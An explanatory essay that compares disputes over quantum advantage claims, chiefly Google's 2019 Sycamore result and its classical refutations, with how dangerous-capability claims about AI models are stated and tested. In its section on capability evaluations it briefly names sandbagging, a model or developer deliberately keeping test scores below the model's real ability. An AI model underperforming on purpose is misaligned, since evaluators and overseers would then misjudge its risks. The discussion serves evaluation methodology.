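# What disputes over quantum advantage teach about verifying dangerous AI capabilities

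## Quantum advantage claims and dangerous-capability claims

Quantum advantage is the ability of a quantum computer to do a defined task faster than any ordinary ("classical") computer available at the time. Google announced the first case in October 2019, under the older name "quantum supremacy", and groups in China, Canada and the United States have announced more than a dozen since. Other researchers then tried to match each result on classical computers. They matched one within two weeks and the first after almost five years, but several remain unmatched.

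A dangerous capability is an AI model's ability to give serious help with large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. AI developers and governments make claims about these abilities too, and an outsider judging one is in much the same position as a physicist reading Google's announcement. In both cases, the claimant owns the system, ran the test and chose what to compare it with. Quantum computing has seven years of public disputes over such claims. No published work appears to compare the two fields in full, so the parallels drawn here are inferences.

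### Why a large quantum circuit is hard to imitate

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a weighted combination of both, and the weights, called amplitudes, determine the odds of reading 0 or 1 when someone measures it. A group of n qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of n 0s and 1s, or 2^n in total (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *The vast world of quantum advantage*). For 35 qubits, that is 34 billion amplitudes, which fill 256 GiB of memory, about what two large graphics processors (GPUs) hold. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so storing the amplitudes for 53 qubits, the size of Google's 2019 machine, takes some 67 million GiB.

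A gate is an elementary operation on one or two qubits. A circuit is a sequence of gates arranged in layers, and the number of layers is its depth. Two-qubit gates entangle the qubits, which means the qubits can no longer be fully described separately.

Classical computers can efficiently simulate some large quantum circuits. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) lists examples: circuits with little entanglement, circuits that use only a restricted family of gates called Clifford gates, and circuits whose output is concentrated on a few strings. Tensor networks, the tool behind most classical simulations, exploit low entanglement. They store the state as many small linked tables of numbers instead of one enormous table, and the tables stay small as long as entanglement stays low. Much of the dispute over quantum advantage is about whether a circuit's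 designers left some structure of this sort that rivals could use to simulate it.

Measuring all the qubits at the end of a circuit yields a single string of bits. Sampling means running the circuit many times to collect many strings, each of which should appear with a probability set by the circuit. With 53 qubits there are about nine million billion possible strings, so a million samples will almost never contain a repeat, and nobody can check the probabilities by counting. Researchers usually use the cross-entropy score (XEB) instead. It averages the probabilities that an ideal, error-free circuit would give the observed strings, then rescales the result so that perfect samples score about 1 and uniformly random ones about 0. Those ideal probabilities still have to be computed on a classical computer.

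Quantum computers are also noisy because every gate has some chance of error, and the errors compound. Fidelity measures how close the state that the machine prepares is to the intended one, from 0 to 1. A 67-qubit circuit that Google ran in 2023 had 880 two-qubit gates, and Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, puts the error rate of such gates at about 0.4 percent. At that rate, two-qubit gate errors alone would reduce the fidelity to about 3 percent (0.996 to the power of 880). Errors in single-qubit gates and measurements lower it further, to the 0.1 percent that Google estimated. In the usual simplified picture, one output string in a thousand comes from the intended circuit and the rest are random. A classical computer imitating the machine only has to match this noisy output, and with the best known methods the computation required falls in proportion to the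 fidelity.

Researchers claiming quantum advantage have so far used three kinds of task. In random circuit sampling, a quantum computer runs a randomly drawn circuit and outputs strings of bits. In Gaussian boson sampling, a device sends specially prepared light through a network of beam splitters and records where the photons come out. In simulation of a physical system, researchers make the qubits behave like, for example, a lattice of interacting magnets, then measure a property of the whole, such as how strongly the magnets line up. The result of such a simulation is usually a number, which a rival can sometimes calculate without imitating the device. After IBM ran a 127-qubit simulation in 2023, one group reproduced the measured values within the error bars by simulating a 30-qubit circuit, in under a second on a single GPU.

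### Where the claims stand

LaRose grades each claim by how far classical simulation has caught up. A claim is *challenged* when someone has greatly cut the time a classical simulation would need, or has called some aspect of the experiment into question. It is *weakly refuted* when a new algorithm could probably simulate the experiment on a near-term classical computer. It is *refuted* when a classical computer has simulated the experiment faster than the quantum computer ran it. The photonic experiments are an example of weak refutation. A 2023 algorithm took 62 minutes to generate ten million samples, while the devices had needed a few hundred seconds, but more classical hardware could close that gap.

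These grades mostly measure how long a claim has gone unrefuted. "Unrefuted" means that nobody has published a good enough simulation, which may be because the task is hard or because few people have tried.

The last entry on LaRose's list, from March 2024, is a claim by the Canadian company D-Wave to have simulated magnetic materials called spin glasses beyond the reach of classical computers. Later classical simulations make it a challenged claim on LaRose's scale. Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, reproduced the behaviour on two- and three-dimensional lattices. Sels (2026), in *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses*, used an approximation that needs little compute to recover the large-scale statistics of the densely connected layout that the tensor networks could not handle.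 Wiersema (2026), in *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo*, came close to the device's accuracy on selected instances of every layout, but needed hundreds of GPU hours where the device takes seconds, and found that the largest instances still required too much compute.

The dispute over IBM's latest claims moved faster. On 30 July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a 70-qubit sampling experiment with built-in error checks. According to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), rivals soon computed the exact probability of every string the device had returned, and the experimenters posted a redesigned 64-qubit version. In November Qiu and colleagues sampled that version and an earlier 70-qubit one on eight GPUs. The 70-qubit run took them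 1,265 seconds, compared with 1,950 on the quantum hardware, which refutes the claim of advantage for that version. The 64-qubit run took 864 seconds, compared with 870, which they treat as a tie. Their method cannot handle a further revision of the experiment.

Google's 2025 "Quantum Echoes" experiment has held up better. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need more than 13,000 times as long to reach comparable accuracy. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) reports that the technique used against IBM's claim in 2023 and against D-Wave's does not work here, though at least one author works at Google.

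| Announced or published | Claimant and size | Task | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | Google, 53 qubits | Random circuit sampling | Refuted (2024) |
| Dec 2020 to Apr 2023 | University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), three experiments; Xanadu, one | Gaussian boson sampling | Weakly refuted (2023) |
| Jun and Sep 2021 | USTC, 56 and 60 qubits | Random circuit sampling | Challenged |
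| Apr 2023 | Google, 67 and 70 qubits | Random circuit sampling | Unrefuted |
| Jun 2023 | IBM, 127 qubits | Physical simulation | Refuted (2023) |
| Mar 2024 | D-Wave, over 500 qubits | Physical simulation | Challenged (2025, 2026) |
| 2025 and 2026 | USTC, 83 qubits; Quantinuum, 56 and 98 qubits | Random circuit sampling | Unrefuted, per Hangleiter |
| 2025 | Google, 65 qubits (Quantum Echoes) | Physical simulation | Unrefuted when last defended, in April 2026 |
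| Jul 2026 | IBM and University of Chicago, 70 qubits | Sampling with error checks | Challenged (2026) |
| 2026 | Related IBM-hardware runs, 70 and 64 qubits | Sampling with error checks | 70 qubits refuted, 64 qubits tied, revised version unrefuted, per Qiu and colleagues |

The companies Qedma (up to 74 qubits) and Algorithmiq (56 qubits) also made simulation claims in July 2026, alongside IBM's. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* lists both as candidates on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site where anyone can post a classical attempt at the same problem.

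Specialists draw opposite conclusions from this record. Hagar (2026) argues in *The NISQ Trap* that, with one clear exception, every flagship claim from today's noisy machines collapsed within eighteen months. Hangleiter argues that the field has achieved quantum advantage, and that the 2019 experiment is the only one in the random-circuit series that anyone has simulated. They disagree partly because they use different criteria. Hangleiter asks whether anyone has produced matching samples, while Hagar also counts a claim as lost when a theorem shows that circuits of its type can be simulated, or when the task turns out to have a structure that classical methods can handle. Hangleiter's view fits LaRose's scale better, since Google's 2023 runs have stood for more than three years. Even so, most of the field is apparently unconvinced. When Hangleiter informally polled quantum computing researchers,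 fewer than half thought anyone had achieved an advantage, and many had dismissed the idea when the 2019 claim fell, without following the later experiments.

### The two halves of an advantage claim

The status column covers only half of what each group claimed. Anyone who announces a quantum advantage claims both that the device did the task and that no rival method could have done it in comparable time. IBM (2026) made both claims in its July press release, describing a computation beyond leading classical methods and giving grounds for trusting that the result was accurate.

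The two parts of a quantum advantage claim rest on different kinds of evidence. Whether the device did the task concerns one machine on one occasion, and better measurement can settle it. The claim that no classical computer can match the device covers every classical algorithm, including those nobody has written yet. For many of these experiments, nobody has rigorously proved that the task is hard for classical computers, so in practice claimants compare their device with the best algorithm known when they publish. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) concludes that a better algorithm can later change what an experiment means.

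The 64-qubit IBM run shows how a claim to outperform classical computers can fail while the claim about what the device did holds up. The experimenters certified a fidelity of at least 0.349, and Qiu and colleagues don't dispute that in their rebuttal. They used eight GPUs to produce the same number of samples in about the same time, with a certified fidelity of at least 0.908.

The two halves of the claim are also hard to establish together. If no classical computer can simulate a circuit, none can check its output either, so a harder task leaves less direct evidence that the device performed it. Experimenters have mostly worked around this by testing smaller or simpler circuits and extrapolating.

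### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much an AI model could contribute to serious harm. Evaluators can't let a model help build a real weapon to see whether the weapon works, so they use proxies, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the real ones. They ask the model expert-level questions about handling pathogens, or have it try to break into a practice computer network. In more expensive studies, they give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compare the groups' progress.

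The result of a dangerous-capability test depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that evaluators use to get the model's best performance. A poor score can reflect a weak model, inadequate elicitation, or sandbagging, in which the model or its developer deliberately keeps the score below the model's real ability.

Developers run most of these tests themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish summaries when they release major models. Third-party evaluators also test some models or audit the developers' own tests. They include the UK government's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the non-profit METR.

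A claim that a model *can* do something dangerous (a presence claim) has two parts, much like a quantum advantage claim. The model has to complete the task, and people have to be unable to do about as well without it. Evaluators call the improvement a model provides uplift, and they measure it against a baseline, the best result people can get by other means. A correct answer about growing a virus provides no uplift if a textbook gives the same answer.

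Developers, though, often need to make the opposite claim, that a model *cannot* give serious help. This absence claim is closest to the part of a quantum advantage claim that concerns rivals, namely that no classical algorithm can match the device. Both cover everything anyone might try, including any prompt, tool or extra training in the model's case, and both rest on how hard people have tried so far. Other physicists have a strong incentive to attack a quantum company's claim, and a published experiment gives them the means. An AI developer, by contrast, may need its claim to stand before it can release a model, and the people best placed to disprove the claim often work for the developer.

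Under developers' safety policies, and now some laws, the results of dangerous-capability tests can affect whether a company releases a model, which requests the model must refuse, and how closely the company guards the files that would let a thief run a copy. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because its tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could give such help, but its policy did not require that to justify the stricter safeguards.

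## Stating a claim so that it can be tested

Verdicts like Hagar's and Hangleiter's depend on the criteria, so anyone checking a claim of quantum advantage first has to establish what the claimant says the machine did and what result would show the claim is false.

### What an advantage claim has to include

Hangleiter sets three criteria for quantum advantage. The quantum computer must solve a task specified beforehand, which means that it receives an input and is programmed for it. As the problem grows, the classical running time must grow faster than the quantum one, ideally exponentially faster. The experiment must also run the problem at a size that no classical computer of the time can solve.

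Each of the two speed criteria makes up for a weakness in the other. If faster growth were enough, a five-qubit experiment would count as an advantage, even though any laptop can simulate five qubits. A modest improvement in classical software could eliminate an advantage that rested only on beating today's machines.

*A framework for quantum advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at IBM and the French quantum company Pasqal, sets two requirements, validation and quantum separation. Separation is looser than Hangleiter's speed criteria, since the quantum computation only has to be more efficient, cheaper or more accurate than classical computing alone. Validation is stricter, and requires rigorous error bars on the computation, an answer that a classical computer can check quickly (such as the prime factors of a large number), or a problem whose answers anyone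 can rank. For example, some methods for estimating a molecule's lowest energy never give a value below the true one, so the lower of two estimates is better.

By this standard, Lanes and colleagues call the random circuit sampling claims of Google and Quantinuum unsubstantiated, because nobody can check the output at full scale. The criteria come from IBM and Pasqal, which compete with both companies, so they deserve scrutiny. But Hangleiter, who regards this family of experiments as the best evidence that quantum advantage exists, also thinks verification is their biggest weakness.

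*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (Menssen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Hangleiter co-wrote, adds that the task must include a target precision. Without one, a classical team can answer with a fast, rough calculation and the quantum team can reply that it wanted a more precise one. The plan also warns that a custom-made task may look hard only because nobody has studied it. Its example is IBM's 2023 simulation, which used a lattice that classical researchers had not worked on.

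### Three versions of random circuit sampling

The instruction "Sample from the output of this random circuit" is incomplete, because no noisy device can follow it exactly. The claimant also has to say how close the device's output must be, and Hangleiter distinguishes three ways of doing so.

The most natural version requires sampling from a distribution within a fixed statistical distance of the ideal one. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Nobody can test this at scale, because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

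Another version of the task is to reach a minimum XEB, averaged over many random circuits. This is the most literal reading of the experiments, since the teams reported XEB. It also needs far fewer samples, roughly one divided by the square of the score, or about a million for a score of 0.001. But someone still has to compute or estimate the ideal probabilities, and the task's difficulty for a classical computer depends heavily on the minimum chosen.

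Hangleiter prefers a third version, which requires samples from a quantum state with a minimum average fidelity to the ideal state. Because experimenters can measure qubits in different ways, called bases, this version needs an extra condition. Without that condition, coin flips would pass.

To see why, suppose the ideal state's amplitudes are all made the same size, but their phases (the angles of these complex numbers) are unchanged. Every string then has the same probability in the usual basis, so a random number generator reproduces the output perfectly. Yet the altered state is still close to the ideal one. Its fidelity is the square of the average of √(2^n p) over all strings, where n is the number of qubits and p is a string's ideal probability. For random circuits that average is about 0.886, which gives a fidelity of π/4, or about 0.79, compared with about 0.001 in Google's large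 experiments.

Hangleiter therefore requires the sampler to commit to one state and be able to produce results in any basis the checker names. Most of the experiments used only one basis, so they did not show this ability directly. He argues that they could have used other bases, because the gates that change the basis had low error rates and the teams saw no sign of noise that depended on later gates. In one recent experiment, the researchers chose the basis after preparing the state.

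Testing the fidelity version still relies on XEB as a proxy and on assumptions about the device's noise. The definition also came after most of the experiments. Hangleiter imagines a "task historian" who objects that the original papers never claimed this. He concedes that the 2019 paper described the task as sampling a circuit's output and the test as a high enough XEB. But he replies that the teams also measured their noise in detail to show that they had prepared the intended state, and that any judgement today should use what the field has learned since. He adds that nobody has ruled out an advantage on the XEB version.

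That is a good account of what the machines can do, but a weaker defence of the 2019 claim as Google worded it. After 2019, researchers found classical programs that reach high XEB with almost no fidelity, and the new definition disqualifies them. However, it doesn't disqualify the tensor-network simulations that matched the 2019 experiment's samples. It is probably fairest to judge the old and new wordings separately and, under the new wording, to give the most weight to experiments that came after it.

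Google and USTC settled the exact gates in their circuits only after calibrating each chip, which is a milder form of the problem because the task then depended partly on the device. Hangleiter considers this acceptable because calibration is a separate experiment and each run starts from a fixed circuit description, but he wants future tasks not to depend on the hardware.

### Four kinds of claim about an AI model

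Claims about dangerous capabilities also need sorting before anyone tests them. A useful way to sort them is by the evidence that would refute them.

| Kind | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The model can break into a well-defended network on its own | Proof that the successes relied on human help, leaked answers or a faulty test, or a failure to repeat them under the same conditions |
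| Absence | The model cannot do this | One documented success within the stated limits |
| Uplift | Novices do better with the model than without it | A large enough controlled comparison that finds no gain, or a smaller one than claimed |
| Comparison | The new model is no more dangerous than the old one | A test of both, with the same tools and budget, in which the new one does clearly better |

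Even a simple claim that a model lacks a capability needs to state a success rate, because one success refutes "cannot" but not "succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts". An outsider's failed attempt is weak evidence against a claim that the model has a capability if the outsider had worse tools or less computing time than the developer.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI moved from an absence claim to a presence claim. Its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two main levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had stopped making the absence claim but was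 not yet making a presence claim, and a critic could have answered it only with strong evidence that Astra lacked the ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. A critic of that conclusion would have to examine the successes behind it.

### How companies word their thresholds

A capability threshold describes an ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with safety policies. Most of these policies include capability thresholds, but the wording varies a great deal.

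Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has some of the vaguest thresholds. A model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote sets the baseline as a world without generative AI, but the threshold doesn't specify who the attackers are, how much help is enough or how anyone would measure the harm. In practice Google relies on "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before the threshold itself. If a model reaches an alert threshold and Google judges that it is still well short of the real one, the company may move the alert threshold. That may be a sensible way to maintain a safety margin, but outsiders can't judge the change unless they know where the alert threshold was before.

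OpenAI's Critical threshold is more concrete. One way to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", but OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened". When it announced in a September blog post that Astra had met the threshold, it paraphrased the condition as working without a person guiding each step. A model that needs a human's help once a day would meet the paraphrased condition but not the original. The paraphrase doesn't change the policy, but readers can't tell from it which standard the testers applied.

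The policy may also change. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra neared the threshold. As with random circuit sampling, a result under new wording would not be directly comparable with a result under the old wording.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, at least specifies an actor (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) and a baseline (unlimited access to the tools available in 2021). The High threshold for cybersecurity depends on whether the model automates attacks, but the same source points out that a model might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything.

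The most detailed wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a model that can replace scarce experts, of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. Footnotes describe the team using the model (millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes), the baseline (the best AI models of 2023) and the scale of harm (comparable to COVID-19 or worse), but don't give a success rate or a time limit. The three companies also use different baselines, so the same model could give "uplift" under Google's policy but not under Anthropic's without anyone making a mistake.

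A numerical threshold can also be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, if capabilities normally advance ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold advance. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and described it as difficult to operationalise. One problem was whether the threshold would be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not.

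### Registering the test in advance

To register a test, a developer writes down the task, scoring rule, limits and pass mark before running it, and files the document somewhere the developer can't secretly change it. If the details are too dangerous to publish, a third-party evaluator can hold them. Any later changes are dated, so anyone can see whether they came before or after the result. Hangleiter requires a pre-specified task, but that requirement concerns how the computer receives its problem, not whether the team announced the pass mark.

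In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to replace prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. According to the policy's change log, predefined tests may miss new risks or prove too cautious, and the company's best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In the same revision, Anthropic removed a rule that testers use 1 percent of computing resources for elicitation.

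In a later post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory trials haven't settled the question, partly because stronger models are available by the time the trials finish.

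These are good reasons not to decide years ahead which test will settle a question, but they don't apply to registering a particular test of a particular model a week before running it. That would still stop a developer from trying several versions and reporting the most convenient one, or from moving the pass mark after seeing the score. Lanes and colleagues recommend that quantum companies define their benchmark problems together with experts in classical computing. The equivalent for AI developers would be to agree on the test with an evaluator who has no stake in the result.

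Google's cyber threshold shows what a registered version might look like. The figures here are only illustrative:

> IT workers with no experience of attacking networks are at least 20 percentage points more likely to take control of a 50-machine practice network when they use Model X (1 March 2027 version, safeguards off). Each worker has 40 hours, standard public security tools and $2,000 of model use. A comparison group has the same time and tools and the internet, but no generative AI.

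Both sides can now say what would prove them wrong, but the test needs many participants. Suppose 10 percent of the comparison group succeed and 30 percent of the group with the model do. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about plus or minus 14 points, so the true gain could be from 6 to 34 points. Halving that margin takes about 240 people per group. The registration should therefore include a third possible verdict, "undecided", and state in advance which safeguards would apply in that case.

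The rewritten claim is also narrower than the original. Taking over a practice network is a proxy for severe harm, so Google would have to argue separately that a 20-point gain on the test implies a serious risk of such harm. Outsiders could at least dispute that argument without also having to dispute the test result.

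## Setting the rival baseline in the Google Sycamore dispute

The comparison group in a registered test like that one is a baseline that researchers can observe directly. In 2019, Google had to estimate its baseline instead of running it, because it claimed that a classical supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match its quantum chip. Less than five years later, a cluster of GPUs completed the task in 86 seconds. Google had made its estimate carefully, but a specific part of it was wrong.

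### How Google arrived at 10,000 years

Google's Sycamore chip had 53 working qubits. Its hardest circuits had 20 cycles, each with a layer of single-qubit gates and a layer of two-qubit gates. Google's 2019 *Nature* paper, *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor*, reported that Sycamore took about 200 seconds to sample one such circuit a million times, with a fidelity of about 0.2 percent.

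To simulate the chip on a classical computer, Arute, Arya and colleagues (2019), in *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"*, used a method that splits the chip's grid into two halves. Each half is small enough to simulate in ordinary memory, but 35 two-qubit gates connect them. Each of these gates can be written as a sum of simpler operations that act on each half separately. The last four gates need two such operations each, and the other 31 need four. Picking one operation for every connecting gate gives a "path", and the exact state is the sum of all 4^31 × 2^4 (about 7 × 10^19) paths.

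The team bundled the paths into 4^30 jobs and timed the first 1,000 of them on Google's cloud. They took 246 seconds on average, using one processor core each. A simulator that only has to match a fidelity of 0.2 percent can stop after adding up about 0.2 percent of the paths, so the total came to:

> 4^30 jobs × 246 seconds × 0.002 ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 core-hours

Simulating Sycamore's task on classical computers would have cost $3.1 trillion at Google's cloud prices. It would have taken about 18,000 years on a million cores, though Google's team listed the time as roughly 10,000 years. The calculation is for a generic machine with a million cores, but people often quote the 10,000-year figure as the time needed on Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

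Google also considered other methods. A tensor-network program running on almost all of Summit produced a million samples from a 12-cycle circuit, at 0.5 percent fidelity, in 1.29 hours. For 14 cycles, the team ran a small part of the computation and extrapolated that all of it would take 68 days. From 16 cycles on, the team judged the method impractical, because fitting the problem into the 512 GB of memory on each Summit node required splitting it into too many pieces. Storing all 2^53 amplitudes is the most direct method, but no supercomputer had enough working memory.

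### IBM's reply

The first reply came on 21 October, two days before Google published its paper, a draft of which had leaked on a NASA server in September. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) at IBM proposed storing the amplitudes on Summit's disks, which could hold 250 PiB. The amplitudes would take up 64 PiB. The IBM team estimated that Summit could calculate every amplitude, with high fidelity, in 2.55 days.

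IBM's researchers had not run the simulation. They estimated how long it would take by rescaling the speed of an earlier 45-qubit simulation on another supercomputer to Summit, and by using published figures and IBM's internal tests for data transfer. Reading and writing the disks accounts for 74 percent of the 2.55 days, so the estimate depends mainly on whether Summit could transfer 2 terabytes a second, close to its maximum reported rate, for almost two days.

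IBM's blog post *On "quantum supremacy"* called 2.5 days a "conservative, worst-case estimate" and concluded that Google had not reached quantum supremacy. IBM was a direct competitor with its own 53-qubit processor. John Martinis of the Google team responded in slides for the Hot Chips conference that IBM was using disks in a non-standard way and that efficient supercomputer code is tricky to write. He supported actually running such programs. He also guaranteed a Sycamore chip with at least 57 qubits, whose amplitudes would take up 1,024 PiB, four times Summit's storage.

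LaRose calls IBM's challenge unsubstantiated because five years later nobody had run the simulation. Google's claim had the same weakness, since both companies extrapolated from smaller computations. But IBM correctly pointed out that Google had ruled out the direct method for lack of memory without counting storage that Summit already had. An outsider in November 2019 had two expert estimates that differed by a factor of more than a million, neither tested by a full run, and should probably have concluded that the baseline was unknown.

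### How tensor-network contraction works

Most of the later replies used tensor networks, which represent each gate in a circuit as a small table of numbers. The table for a two-qubit gate has 16 entries, one for each combination of two input bits and two output bits. Wires link the tables, and each wire carries a 0 or a 1. To find the amplitude of one output string, a program fixes the bits at both ends of the circuit and considers every way of assigning 0s and 1s to the wires in between. For each assignment, it multiplies the matching entries from all the tables, and the amplitude is the sum of these products.

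A simple example has one qubit and two identical gates. Each gate's table has four entries, all equal to 1/√2 except the one for input 1 and output 1, which is −1/√2. The qubit starts at 0 and passes through both gates, with one wire between them. For output 0, the two settings of that wire contribute 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 1. For output 1, they contribute 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, so the qubit always ends at 0.

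With hundreds of wires, there are too many assignments to list. The program instead merges the tables two at a time, summing over the wires they share. Researchers call this contraction. A merged table has an entry for every combination of values on its open wires, so each additional open wire doubles its size. A table with 30 open wires fits on one GPU, but one with 53 takes up IBM's 64 PiB. The order of the merges doesn't change the answer, but it determines how large the tables get, and therefore how much time and memory the program needs. Finding the best order is itself a hard problem.

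Slicing deals with tables that are still too large. The program fixes a wire at 0 and contracts the network, then does the same with the wire fixed at 1, and adds the results. Each sliced wire shrinks the tables but doubles the number of jobs, which can run on separate processors.

Slicing also lets a simulator do less work by accepting lower accuracy. Suppose the program in the example above keeps only the slice with the middle wire at 0. Both outputs then get an amplitude of 1/2, so after rescaling they are equally likely, although the true circuit always gives 0. The fidelity between this state and the correct one is 1/2. In a large random circuit the slices contribute about equally, so skipping half of them halves both the fidelity and the work. A rival simulation that only has to match a fidelity of 0.2 percent can skip about 99.8 percent of the slices.

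### From 195 days to 86 seconds

In February 2020, Gray and Kourtis found much better ways to search for contraction orders. They estimated that Summit could reproduce Google's experiment in 195 days. According to the review *Quantum Advantage* (2026), they assumed Summit would run at 68 percent of its peak speed.

Later that month, another group simulated 54 qubits and 20 cycles at about Google's fidelity on a single processor core in under 48 hours. But they used a different two-qubit gate, which is a sum of two simpler operations, while Google's is a sum of four. With gates like Google's, their method couldn't reach the required fidelity. In May, a team at Alibaba estimated that simulating the real circuit would take 12 hours, assuming their hardware ran at full efficiency. As LaRose points out, the hardware had reached only about 15 percent efficiency on 14-cycle circuits, and at that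 rate the simulation would take 80 hours.

In March 2021, Pan and Zhang, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, simulated the 20-cycle circuit. In five days on 60 GPUs, they produced a million bit strings with a cross-entropy score of 0.739, far above Sycamore's 0.002. However, they had left only 21 of the 53 output bits free, so all their strings agreed on the other 32, while Sycamore's samples were independent. To get independent samples, they would have had to repeat the calculation thousands of times.

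That autumn, a team using China's Sunway supercomputer, with almost 42 million cores, drew one independent sample in 276 seconds. A million samples at that rate would take almost nine years. But if the supercomputer is allowed the same errors as Sycamore, it needs only about 2,000 good samples, which it can mix with 998,000 random strings. Drawing those 2,000 samples would take a little over six days.

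In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) then removed the correlations without repeating the computation thousands of times. They chose about a million random groups of 64 strings, calculated amplitudes for all of them in one contraction, and drew one string from each group. To make this feasible, they split the network into a computationally demanding "head" and a "tail" containing all the output bits, so that they could reuse the head's result for every string.

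They reduced the computation further by cutting eight wires, in pairs, at four two-qubit gates. Each cut fixes a wire at 0 and drops the other slice, which halves the fidelity, so eight cuts leave 2^−8, or about 0.39 percent. Smaller approximations reduced this to 0.37 percent, still almost twice Sycamore's fidelity. The team then sliced 16 more wires to fit the problem into GPU memory and ran all 65,536 (2^16) resulting jobs. Each job took 427 seconds on a GPU, so 512 GPUs needed about 15 hours.

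The team also estimated that an exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion operations a second, could ideally finish in "a few dozens of seconds". That estimate assumes much higher efficiency than the 19 percent they achieved. At 19 percent, their run would take about seven minutes on such a machine, which is slower than Sycamore.

In June 2024, Zhao and colleagues combined these techniques on 1,432 GPUs and produced three million samples in 86.4 seconds. LaRose counts this as the first full refutation, although Sycamore used less energy, 4.3 kWh compared with 13.7 kWh.

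That verdict depends partly on which version of the task is meant. Zhao and colleagues contracted only 0.03 percent of their slices, which by the rule above gives a fidelity of about 0.03 percent. They then selected strings that score well, raising the cross-entropy score to 0.2 percent and matching Sycamore on the measure Google used to judge its samples. But Arute and colleagues defined the classical task by its fidelity, and the same cluster would have needed roughly seven times as long, or about ten minutes, to reach 0.2 percent fidelity. The 2024 run therefore matched Sycamore's score and speed but apparently not its fidelity, which the 2021 run had matched at a slower speed than Sycamore's. A larger cluster could presumably match all three, and Zhao and colleagues have reported a further 50-fold improvement, unpublished at the time.

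| Date | Who | Hardware and time | Output | Run or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | Google (Arute and colleagues) | A million cores, 10,000 years | A million samples, 0.2% fidelity | Estimated from 1,000 timed jobs |
| Oct 2019 | IBM (Pednault and colleagues) | Summit with 64 PiB of disk, 2.55 days | Every amplitude, high fidelity | Estimated, never run |
| Feb 2020 | Gray and Kourtis | Summit, 195 days | Samples at Google's fidelity | Estimated |
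| May 2020 | Alibaba | 12 hours at full efficiency | Samples at 0.2% fidelity | Estimated |
| Mar 2021 | Pan and Zhang | 60 GPUs, 5 days | A million correlated strings | Run |
| Nov 2021 | Sunway team | 42 million cores, 276 seconds | One independent sample | Run |
| Nov 2021 | Pan and colleagues | 512 GPUs, 15 hours | A million independent samples, 0.37% fidelity | Run |
| Nov 2021 | Pan and colleagues | Exascale machine, a few dozen seconds | The same | Estimated |
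| Jun 2024 | Zhao and colleagues | 1,432 GPUs, 86.4 seconds | Three million samples, score of 0.002 | Run |

### What was wrong with the first estimate

Google got a lot right. It timed real jobs, required the classical simulation to match only the chip's low fidelity, and tried other simulation methods. It disclosed that it hadn't implemented a known trick that could have made the simulation 16 times faster. In *Nature* it wrote only that its benchmarks "currently" indicated a classical runtime of 10,000 years. It also published its circuits and samples, which made the later simulations much easier to attempt.

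Arute and colleagues mistakenly believed that their figures were a lower bound on the time a classical computer would need, because jobs running side by side would slow each other down. That is only true of the method they timed. For classical computing as a whole, the time one method needs is an *upper* bound, since the best method can't be slower and may be far faster. Pan and colleagues made this objection in 2021, pointing out that Google's figure came from a specific algorithm and not from a theorem about every algorithm.

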